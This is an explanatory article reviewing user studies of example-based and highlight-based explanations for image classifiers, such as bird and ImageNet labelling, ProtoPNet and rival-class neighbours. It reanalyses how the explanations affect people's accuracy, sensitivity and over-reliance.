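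The five pairs give a nearly complete account of the comparison. When the researchers let EMD-Corr use all 2,401 pairs, its accuracy on birds rose only to 85.42%. But the five patches are not always the ones a birdwatcher would choose, and some contain only background. CHM-Corr's accuracy fell to 81.54% when the researchers made it use five body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail. A box on a patch of grass may therefore accurately show how the classifier works, even if it makes a correct label look doubtful.

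### Separating the boxes from the images

The researchers tested six displays on ImageNet (354 lay people) and on birds (355), with about 60 people per display in each collection. Participants had to pass a short test without a mistake before accepting or rejecting 30 labels. Before each question, they saw other training images of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for birds. Two groups saw the images that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr had selected, but with the boxes hidden, so comparing them with the groups who saw the boxes isolates the effect of the boxes.

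Half of the labels were wrong, so the share of wrong labels that a group rejected equals its accuracy plus its overall rejection rate minus 50%. This also lets us calculate the shares for right and wrong labels in the hidden-box groups. The last two columns are estimates of sensitivity and bias from the pooled answers.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy | Right bird labels accepted | Wrong bird labels rejected | d′, birds | c, birds |
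|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% | 90% | 41.22% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plain neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% | 96% | 33.22% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% | 93% | 35.36% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.87% | 67.64% | 85% | 50.34% | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% | 93% | 38.78% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.23% | 69.72% | 86% | 53.45% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

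On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 1.2 points higher with them for EMD-Corr and 0.3 points lower for CHM-Corr. People who saw no explanation were the most accurate, mainly because they rejected more of the wrong labels. But they judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs, so their higher accuracy doesn't prove that explanations made people less accurate.

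On birds, the boxes raised users' accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr, both significant gains. The entire improvement came from wrong labels, which users rejected about 15 points more often with boxes. However, they also rejected correct labels about seven or eight points more often.

In one example, both the plain classifier and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's images and boxes rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CHM-Corr's more varied images contained more evidence against the label, and that some boxes lay on uninformative background, which may have made people suspicious. The hidden-box groups allow a rough test of these explanations. The boxes mattered much more than the choice of images. Moving from plain neighbours to CHM-Corr's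 images without boxes raised the rejection of wrong labels by 5.6 points, and adding the boxes raised it by another 14.7. For EMD-Corr, the increases were 2.1 and 15.0 points.

### More suspicion, but no better judgement

The sensitivity column suggests that the boxes did not help people tell right labels from wrong ones. For CHM-Corr, d′ was 1.17 both with and without boxes, and for EMD-Corr it was slightly lower with boxes. Without boxes, people accepted labels far too readily for a test in which half were wrong. The boxes reduced this bias, moving people closer to the neutral point.

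The researchers describe plain neighbours as poorly calibrated because users accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels. But these users also accepted almost all of the right ones, and their sensitivity was the highest in the table. This sensitivity comparison is less reliable than the one between shown and hidden boxes because it involves different classifiers.

Whether extra suspicion is useful depends on how often the classifier is wrong. CHM-Corr is wrong on about 17% of the test birds. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would score about 81% with the boxes and 84% without them, while accepting every label would score 83%. They would score highest with plain neighbours, at about 87%. For CHM-Corr, the boxes raise accuracy only if more than about 31% of the labels are wrong. Still, in every 100 real predictions, the boxes would lead users to reject two or three more wrong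 labels and five or six more correct ones. That might be worthwhile when accepting a wrong label is dangerous, as in identifying mushrooms to eat.

### The claim of complementary performance

Nguyen and colleagues also report that person and classifier together did better than either alone. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers. In the calculation, the classifier's label stands whenever its confidence reaches a threshold, and users judge the rest:

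team accuracy = (share above threshold × classifier's accuracy there) + (share below × users' accuracy there).

For the ordinary network on ImageNet, the threshold was 45%. The classifier handled 88.5% of the photographs and was right on 89.15% of them, while users were right on 84.62% of the rest. Their combined accuracy was 88.63%, compared with 86.11% for the baseline, a threshold rule like the one in the 2021 study.

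| Classifier | Birds: alone / team | Gain | ImageNet: alone / team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 87.38% / 87.45% | +0.07 | 86.11% / 88.63% | +2.52 |
| Plain neighbours | 87.40% / 86.66% | −0.74 | 85.95% / 87.24% | +1.29 |
| EMD-Corr | 86.88% / 86.86% | −0.02 | 85.91% / 88.02% | +2.11 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.48% / 86.25% | +0.77 | 85.36% / 87.89% | +2.53 |
| Average | 86.78% / 86.80% | +0.02 | 85.83% / 87.94% | +2.11 |

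On ImageNet the gain is believable, because many of the labels below the threshold are right and people recognise everyday objects well enough to tell which ones. On birds the average gain is almost zero, and two of the four teams did worse than their classifier, so the paper's claim that teams consistently beat the classifiers is wrong for birds.

However, the bird result may be slightly too pessimistic. It uses users' answers from the experiment, where about 91% of the ordinary network's low-confidence labels were wrong, compared with about 61% in the full collection. If users accepted 90% of the right labels in this group, their accuracy on a realistic mixture would be about 69% instead of 59%, and the team's accuracy would rise by almost another percentage point.

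The comparison with people alone is weaker. The paper compares the ImageNet team's 88.63% with 81.56% for users who judged every label, but the second figure comes from a test in which half the labels were wrong. If only 17% had been wrong, which is the network's actual error rate, those users would have scored about 88.5%, nearly the same as the team. They also saw the classifier's label and confidence throughout, so the study did not measure how well people do without help.

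Nor does the gain say much for the boxes. On both collections, the network without any explanation produced the most accurate team.

### Varying examples and heatmaps separately

While the bird experiment asked people to judge labels, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested simulatability in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. They told 631 people that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess which of two categories it had chosen for each of 150 photographs. The robot was a modified ResNet-50 that had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each photograph it got wrong, the two options were the true category and the robot's mistaken choice.

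The researchers' approach, Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as a lesson and picks the examples most likely to lead a simulated learner to the robot's answer. Participants who received examples saw four, two from each category. If y* is the category the robot chose and y the alternative, the examples score

helpfulness = p(input | examples of y*) / [p(input | examples of y*) + p(input | examples of y)],

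where p measures how well the input fits with the two examples of a category. "Helpful" examples scored above 0.8. "Random" ones were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a good many of them pointed to the category that the robot had not chosen.

The 15 conditions combined these examples with heatmaps on every image and with real or anonymous category names. To make a heatmap, the researchers covered the image with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident of its label.

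Without any explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they would. They predicted 85.3% of its right answers but only 32.5% of its mistakes. With category names, helpful examples and heatmaps together, they predicted 78.9% of the right answers and 44.0% of the mistakes. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. This gain would disappear if the classifier were wrong less than about 36% of the time. By the same rough calculation as for the birds, sensitivity barely changed (0.60 to 0.65), and people mainly expected more mistakes than before.

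Across all the conditions, heatmaps and examples had different effects:

- **Heatmaps** raised the odds of a correct guess by about 54% when the robot was wrong and lowered them by about 43% when it was right. In both cases people had become less likely to choose the true category, so the heatmaps encouraged them to expect errors in general.
- **Examples** as such made no significant difference, whether the robot was right or wrong. But helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct guess compared with random ones when the robot was right. When it was wrong, they had no clear effect.

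Yang and colleagues conclude that examples and highlighted regions complement each other. However, many of the random sets of examples were misleading, so part of the apparent benefit of helpful examples may reflect the harm done by bad ones.

The method would also be risky in an accept-or-reject task. One photograph in the study showed a barn that the robot had labelled a flagpole. Bayesian Teaching would select images of barns and flagpoles that make "flagpole" seem the natural answer. Such examples are suited to teaching someone to predict the robot's answers, but not to helping them catch its error.

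A follow-up by Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offers an account of why highlighted regions arouse suspicion. It proposes that people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves. For each possible label,

belief after the heatmap ∝ belief before × exp[−λ(1 − s)],

where s is the similarity between the heatmap and the regions people would mark for that label, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the two diverge. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a network called a picture "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 20%. If the heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the toaster regions and 0.8 to the quill regions, and λ is 5, the belief in "quill" rises to about 75%.

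The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of them misclassified. One group of people outlined the regions they thought important for each label, and another group guessed the network's answers from heatmaps. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with those guesses (0.86). The study used heatmaps without examples, but the same reasoning would explain the bird results. No one would have drawn a box on a blurred background, so people doubt the label even when it is right.

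### A single box on a single neighbour

Boxes can also make a wrong label more acceptable. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) added boxes to explanations produced after an ordinary network had made its prediction. Their method finds the most important region of the input and searches the 50 nearest training images for the region with the most similar features. It then shows that one training image with the input and marks the matching region in each. A training region qualifies only if its importance to its own image's classification is more than a fifth of the maximum for that image.

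In the user study, 163 people rated from 1 to 5 how correct the network's labels were. They saw eight correct labels, which served only to check attention, and 24 wrong ones, split into two sets of 12. Half the participants saw the first set with boxes and the second without, and the other half saw the reverse.

The main reported difference is between two sets of photographs that were both shown with boxes (average ratings 1.93 and 1.77), so it reflects the choice of photographs, not the effect of the boxes. The researchers then looked at labels that people had found plausible despite the official answer, such as "lemon" for a pot pie decorated with lemons. One set had four such labels, and their average rating rose from 2.83 without boxes to 3.04 with them (p = 0.036, one-tailed).

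Kenny and colleagues describe this as appropriate calibration, since the box shows that the network was responding to the lemon, which is in the picture. That interpretation is reasonable for the pot pie, but the effect was a fifth of a point on four photographs that the researchers singled out after seeing the data, and it would not have been significant in a two-tailed test. The study also did not measure how boxes affect people's judgments of correct labels.

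### Letting users choose the patches

One remedy for boxes that sometimes fall on grass is to let the user move them. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces an interface for CHM-Corr that lets users select patches of the input and watch the prediction and its matching images change. In one example, CHM-Corr labelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but labelled it correctly once the user included the beak. Users still had to accept or reject the original label.

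Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about bird labels, half of which were wrong. They used the control about twice per photograph.

| Display | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | 72.68% | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Patches chosen by the user | 73.57% | 86.79% | 59.39% |

The difference in accuracy is not significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because scores varied widely between batches of 20 decisions. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six.

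The researchers also split the answers by whether the classifier's label changed after the user chose new patches. People rejected a wrong original label 52.55% of the time when it stayed the same, 62.11% when it changed to another wrong label, and 65.43% when it changed to the right one. They accepted a right original label 90.80% of the time when it stayed the same and 75.21% when it changed. People evidently took a stable prediction as a sign of reliability.

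This inference was sensible. If these categories cover all the decisions, the published rates imply that about three-quarters of the right labels stayed the same, compared with between 28% and 47% of the wrong ones. But a wrong label that stays the same then looks more convincing than it did before. Nguyen and colleagues add that most birds in the collection are large and centred, so the classifier was usually already using a suitable part of the image. Users might gain more from the control in cluttered scenes.

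### Using the regions to select the examples

Highlighted regions can also help a system choose similar images, even when users don't see them. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, then trained it again with a heatmap of each photograph as an extra input alongside the colours. Averaged over the classes, the nearest image had the right diagnosis 84% of the time, up from 77%, but for a group that includes squamous cell carcinoma, the figure fell from 69% to 59%.

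One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 lesions unaided. After a day's break, they saw the same lesions again, rotated by 180°, alongside the six nearest images and their diagnoses. They did not see the heatmaps.

Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. Readers corrected 224 earlier mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. They missed 14 of the 64 melanomas, down from 21, and wrongly called 81 other lesions melanoma, down from 171.

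This improvement is much larger than any in the bird or ImageNet experiments, but the readers also saw a confirmed diagnosis with each retrieved image. A majority vote among the six diagnoses was right 89.2% of the time, so readers could have gained 27 points by copying the most common label. They gained 22.7 on average, and only two of the nine beat the vote. Almost 80% of the lesions were ordinary moles, so even a reader who gave that answer every time would have beaten the unaided average.

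How much the heatmaps themselves contributed to the readers' accuracy is unknown, because no group worked with images from the network trained without heatmaps. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so some of the gain could come from seeing the lesions a second time.

Ford and Keane compared ordinary neighbours with examples chosen using important regions, though they used Kannada digits rather than birds. The region-based examples helped people detect errors without lowering their confidence in correct labels, whereas the boxes on birds led people to reject more labels, both correct and incorrect. Ford and Keane have not yet tested their method in real decisions, but they suggest trying it in settings such as clinical triage.

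## Examples from the predicted class or from its rivals

In most of the studies so far, participants saw training images only from the class that the classifier had predicted. The birdwatcher, for example, would see a row of Lincoln's sparrows but no song sparrow to compare them with.

### Why a wrong label still gets a good match

When a classifier mislabels a song sparrow as a Lincoln's sparrow, the example retrieved from the predicted class is still likely to match the photograph well. The network assigns the label because the photograph's features resemble those of Lincoln's sparrows, and the search then returns the closest of about 30 training photographs of that species.

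Adding photographs to the class can shorten the distance to the closest one but never lengthen it. If the class is large enough, the search will find a Lincoln's sparrow in the same pose and light as the birdwatcher's song sparrow. It would probably have found a close match whether the label was right or wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how little the birdwatcher learns from such a match:

odds that the label is right after a good match = odds before × (share of right labels with a good match ÷ share of wrong labels with a good match).

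Suppose that 95% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones come with a good match (these figures are invented). A good match is then 1.19 times as likely with a correct label as with a wrong one, so seeing one raises odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the label to only about 7 to 1. A match is strong evidence only where wrong labels rarely come with one, as on ImageNet, where lorikeets looked obviously different from the bee-eater.

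One remedy is to show images from other likely classes as well, so that the birdwatcher can judge which of several species the bird resembles most. In *PCNN* (short for "probable-class nearest neighbours"), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed showing the closest training image from each of the five classes to which the classifier gives the highest probabilities.

The paper's figures for an ordinary bird network give an idea of how often the true species would appear. The network's first choice was right for 85.86% of the test photographs, and the true species was among its first five choices for 97.48%. When the first choice is wrong, the other four images therefore include the true species in about

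(97.48 − 85.86) / (100 − 85.86) ≈ 82%

of cases. In about half of all cases, it is the network's second choice. Neighbours from the predicted class would never include it.

### The experiment with bird photographs

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two displays in a task where people accepted or rejected the classifier's prediction. Thirty-three lay volunteers from their university saw the five nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. Each person judged the predictions for 30 photographs, drawn from a pool of 300 that the classifier got right and 300 that it got wrong.

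The predictions came from a classifier that itself compares the input with images from rival classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 first gives each species a confidence score. For its ten most probable species, a second network then compares the input with that species' nearest neighbour and scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the two are to show the same species. The classifier multiplies the two scores and predicts the species with the highest product. Its three leading candidates for one photograph of a lazuli bunting were:

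| Species | ResNet-50 confidence | Comparison score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The comparison corrected the label in this case and raised accuracy across all the test birds from 85.83% to 88.59%. So images from rival classes contain useful information, at least for a program trained to use it.

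People also did better with them. In the table, d′ and c are estimates from each group's overall rates.

| Source of the five images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| Five most probable classes | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

People who saw only the predicted class accepted most wrong labels, as did users who saw plain neighbours in the 2022 study. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier wrongly predicted "Caspian tern". Five pictures of Caspian terns didn't show users that other terns look almost the same, but the mixed display did.

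The ten-point gain in accuracy slightly overstates the difference. By chance, 53% of the labels in the predicted-class group were wrong, compared with 50% in the rival-class group, and a higher share of wrong labels lowers the accuracy of people who accept nearly every label. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the scores would have been about 56.6% and 64.5%. That eight-point gap is still about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

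If the rival images had only made people more willing to reject, without improving their judgement, people would have scored about 60.4%. That accounts for a little under half of the eight-point gain, and better sensitivity accounts for the rest. The evidence for greater suspicion is stronger than the evidence for better sensitivity. By a rough calculation, the change in c is about six standard errors, while the rise in d′ is only about 1.7. The rival images almost certainly made people more suspicious, and they probably also made them better judges, which the boxes in the 2022 study did not do.

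The experiment had no group without images, so it does not show that rival images are better than none. In the 2022 study, people who judged bird labels without an explanation scored 65.50%, about the same as the rival-class group here. The comparison is loose, because those people judged a different classifier's labels and had passed a screening test. Still, the main benefit of rival images may be that they avoid the over-reliance that predicted-class neighbours encourage.

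The choice of classifier may also have made the predicted-class display look worse than it usually is. The comparison network tends to remove labels whose nearest neighbour looks unlike the input, so the remaining mistakes, which participants had to catch, were probably the ones with the most convincing neighbours.

It is also unclear how much participants relied on the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues state that they hid it to avoid bias, but their sample screens include it. One shows a guess of "painted bunting" with 10% confidence. A participant who saw that number could have rejected the label without looking at the pictures.

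The rival-class display added four other species, but it also cut the number of images of the predicted species from five to one. With only one image, a difference in pose or plumage can make a correct label look wrong. People might reject fewer correct labels if the display had three images of the predicted species and one from each of two rivals, but the experiment did not test this.

### How often the classifier must be wrong

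Whether the rival images improve accuracy depends on the error share. If r is the share of labels that are right, the two displays give equal accuracy when

0.9099r + 0.2228(1 − r) = 0.7978r + 0.4931(1 − r),

which gives r ≈ 0.71. Rival images win only if the classifier is right less often than that. The next table applies each group's rates to four error shares and adds the score of a user who accepts every label.

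| Share of labels that are wrong | Accept everything | Predicted class only | Five most probable classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 39% | 49% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| 29% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 11.41% (this classifier on all test birds) | 89% | 83% | 76% |

At the classifier's real accuracy of 88.59%, people would be most accurate if they accepted every label, less accurate with predicted-class neighbours, and least accurate with rival images. The three strategies are about equally accurate when roughly 29% of labels are wrong. Above that rate, rival images give the highest accuracy, and below it, accepting every label does, so predicted-class neighbours are hardly ever the best option.

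Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic. About 11 of 100 ordinary predictions would be wrong. Users would catch about six of these with rival images and about three with predicted-class neighbours. However, they would also reject about 18 right labels with rival images, compared with about eight with predicted-class neighbours. Rival images are therefore better if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it surely would be for someone picking mushrooms to eat.

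A rejection may also do little harm if the user can do something useful next. Someone who rejects "Lincoln's sparrow" and sees that the song sparrow in the next picture fits better can correct the label, whereas a user who has seen only Lincoln's sparrows has to start again. The accept-or-reject task doesn't measure such corrections.

### Behaviour when errors are rare

These calculations assume that people would accept and reject at the same rates if errors were less common, but research on rare targets suggests that those rates may change. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew in advance what share of the cells would be cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells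 on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

If people treat wrong labels in the same way, they will reject fewer labels of both kinds in practice than in an experiment where half are wrong. They would then make fewer of the needless rejections that rival images cause, but they would also catch fewer errors. If the users of rival images became as ready to accept labels as the predicted-class group had been, and kept their own d′ of 0.82, they would score about 85% at an error share of 11.41%. Accepting everything would score 88.59%. With that d′, even the best possible value of c would beat accepting everything by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The assumption about behaviour therefore affects how the two displays compare, but not the conclusion that neither makes checking every label worthwhile on accuracy alone.

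Epping and colleagues also tested a way to keep people alert. On DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images, they mixed test images with known answers into the ordinary work and gave people feedback on them. The share of ordinary images that showed cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share among the test images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work. A developer could similarly mix known wrong labels into a stream of predictions, although people in the experiment labelled cells themselves, without a classifier's advice.

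### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Another way to deal with rare errors is to have people judge only the labels below a confidence threshold. The 2022 study's team calculation used this approach, and roughly 61% of the bird labels below the threshold were wrong. At that error rate, rival images would give 61% accuracy, compared with 49% for predicted-class neighbours and 39% for accepting every label (first row of the table). These figures assume that people would judge uncertain cases as well as they judged the mixture in the experiment. They might not, since the photographs that confuse a classifier are often blurred or show a partly hidden subject.

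Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an advantage for this division of labour in another visual task. Participants inferred the missing panel of a pattern with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Twenty people who saw the AI's probability for each option solved 60.5% of the puzzles correctly. The researchers then recalculated the results, keeping the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and the person's answer otherwise, which raised the score to 69.5%.

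The gain came from keeping correct AI answers that people would have overruled. Under the rule, the final answer was correct in 95.0% of the cases where the AI was right, up from 75.8%. The share of AI errors that ended in a correct answer fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. These figures were calculated from a small group's existing answers, and the puzzles involved no training images. The result supports sending only uncertain cases to people, but it doesn't show which images they should see.

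### Contrasting examples and opinions of the classifier

An earlier and much larger study measured how examples from other classes affect what people think of a classifier. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of explanation on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a program tries to recognise it. "Normative" explanations showed training drawings of the object the person had meant to draw, for example other people's avocados for someone who had drawn an avocado. "Comparative" explanations showed similar drawings from other classes, for example pears and potatoes.

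When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the program better and rated its ability more highly. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes surprised people and exposed the program's limitations. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which reviews the study, neither kind had any effect when the program recognised the drawing correctly.

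This result doesn't support showing predicted-class neighbours, because a normative example comes from the true class, which the person who made the drawing already knows. A birdwatcher doesn't know the true class, and when the label is wrong, the predicted-class neighbours come from a different one. QuickDraw users also didn't have to work out whether the program had made a mistake, and the study measured their opinions of the program, not their ability to detect its errors. If a program confuses avocados with potatoes, an explanation that lowers people's opinion of it may help them judge it more accurately.

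### Choosing the images to contrast

A display of rival classes still needs a rule for choosing an image from each class. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this rule can matter. Lay people had to tell butterflies from moths, or normal chest X-rays from those with pneumonia. They saw one training image from each class but not the classifier's prediction, so they had to decide by comparing the pictures. About 30 people took part in each condition of the butterfly task.

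The researchers chose the images with two kinds of features. One kind came from an ordinary network, trained only to classify. The other came from a network that had also learned from people's judgements of which of two images looked more like a third. For every judgement that image x⁺ looked more like x than x⁻ did, training added the penalty

max[ d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 1, 0 ],

which disappears once x⁻ is at least one unit further from x than x⁺ is. This pushes the network's distances towards human judgements of similarity.

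| Images shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary features | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, features trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from predicted class and furthest from the other, ordinary features | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from predicted class and furthest from the other, features trained on human judgements | 97.8% | 90.0% |

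With ordinary features, the nearest images were no better than random ones on X-rays and much worse on butterflies. An ordinary network may place two pictures close together because of details that people don't notice or don't consider important. The neighbours in the bird experiment were also selected using an ordinary network's features, so better features might have made the rival images more useful. However, telling apart 200 bird species is much harder than telling apart two classes, so a gain as large as the one for butterflies seems unlikely.

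In the last two rows, accuracy rose with a display that Liu and colleagues call "persuasive" because it pairs a good match from the predicted class with a poor match from the other class. People then tend to give the classifier's answer even though they never see it. This raised accuracy because the ordinary classifier was right about 97% of the time on both tasks. When the classifier is wrong, the same display pairs a convincing image from the wrong class with an unconvincing one from the right class. Liu and colleagues used it only to test their features and advise against using it in practice. A rival image is a fair test of a label only if the search for a good match is as thorough in the rival class as in the predicted one.

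The choice of rival class matters too. The PCNN display uses the classes that the classifier ranks as most probable, but these may not be the ones that the user would confuse. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests explanations that contrast the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have given, and compares them with explanations that use a random alternative. For a birdwatcher who knows only house sparrows, the most instructive rival might be a house sparrow, even if the classifier gave that class almost no probability.

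Another option is to choose rivals that differ from the input in one informative detail. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) tests this on AI models that answer questions about images, where the choice of examples also affects the answers. In one example, a model had to identify a magnolia warbler using retrieved pictures of birds. A search for similar images returned too many myrtle warblers, and the model answered "myrtle warbler". The paper's method added birds that looked much like the input but differed in a specific feature, such as the black markings on the head, and the model then answered correctly. Such pairs might also help people by drawing attention to the feature that separates the species, but the example involves only a model.

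### Typical examples of the predicted class

Choosing typical images instead of the closest ones, as Ford and Keane did, may also weaken the selection effect without showing any rivals. When a label is wrong, a typical member of the predicted class is more likely to look different from the input than the member that most resembles it.

In one study, 98 people judged 36 classifications of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical examples rated the wrong classifications 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Average ratings for the right classifications were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). Overall, people who saw typical examples judged 70% of the classifications correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for the other group. The remaining answers were presumably neutral ratings.

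The improvement is smaller than in the bird experiment, but if it held in ordinary use, typical examples would help no matter how often the classifier was wrong, whereas rival images raise accuracy only when errors are common. Digits are a favourable case, however, because a handwritten digit has one standard form and a clear departure from it suggests a different digit. Males, females and young birds of the same species can look quite different, so a typical picture might show an adult male and lead the birdwatcher to reject a correctly labelled female.

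## Explanations that match parts of images

The studies so far used whole photographs as examples, even where boxes marked parts of them. A part-prototype classifier instead stores patches of training images and computes its label from how well they match the input. The birdwatcher might see the sparrow's breast next to the breast of one Lincoln's sparrow and its crown next to the crown of another. People could then check each match separately and perhaps notice a bad one.

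### How patches lead to a label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and compared it to an ornithologist who explains an identification by pointing out typical parts of the bird. To find the region that best matches each prototype, ProtoPNet first uses a neural network to turn the photograph into a coarse grid, with a list of features for each cell. It then compares every cell with every prototype, which is a feature list of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between the two lists, their similarity is

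s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only the highest similarity for each prototype counts towards the weighted sum that decides the species.

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7, so one very close match can outweigh several loose ones.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes three steps in training ProtoPNet. The first step changes the features so that photographs of a species have cells close to that species' prototypes and far from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, which is why ProtoPNet can display a real patch for every prototype. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

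The scores therefore determine the label. The pictures are less certain, because the program has to translate a cell of the grid back into a region of the photograph. A patch also doesn't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a way to estimate how much each one matters.

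*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree, which needs only about a tenth as many prototypes and identifies a bird in at most ten yes-or-no steps. The paper calls the result "fully simulatable", meaning a person could follow the same steps and reach the same answer.

HIVE did not test that claim on the full tree, because participants made only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail, showed participants the pairs of patches and matching regions, and asked them to rate how similar each pair looked.

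### One prediction at a time

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 people from an online recruitment site, for a total of 950 participants. Each study tested one kind of explanation on one task. Besides the two part-prototype classifiers, they tested GradCAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows that evidence as a heatmap.

In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one explanation and rated how confident they were in the classifier's prediction. The table shows how often they believed the prediction, along with rough estimates of sensitivity and bias calculated from the pooled rates. The last column gives their accuracy in the four-way choice task for birds that the classifier had labelled correctly.

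| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ | c | Four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best, and by a rough calculation its lead was about 2.2 standard errors over GradCAM but only 1.3 over ProtoTree. Even with ProtoPNet, if a fifth of the predictions were wrong, people would judge about 68% of predictions correctly, compared with 80% for someone who believed them all.

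Kim and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept a claim when it comes with an explanation. That may be right, but the study had no group without explanations. Because the researchers had hidden the species names, participants in such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may simply have expected a computer program to be right most of the time.

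### Four candidates at once

GradCAM went from last place to first in the four-way choice task, where guessing is right 25% of the time. This is probably because a heatmap is hard to judge by itself, since it tends to cover the bird whether or not the label is right. When users see all four heatmaps together, the one for the correct species may look more compact or better centred than the others. ProtoPNet users had to compare several sets of small patches, many of which probably looked about equally good.

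However, picking out the strongest heatmap is useful only if the classifier is right. For misclassified birds, GradCAM users found the true species 26.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When asked which species the classifier had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. GradCAM's high score in the main task may therefore show that people could recognise the classifier's prediction, which was always correct in that task. BagNet users found the true species for 32.0% of misclassified birds. Kim and colleagues did not run this part of the test for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so nobody knows whether patches would have done better.

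ProtoTree's 33.8% comes from a different task, in which users judged whether each of two patches was present instead of comparing four explanations. Their two answers led to one of four species. If both judgements were equally accurate, each was right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing.

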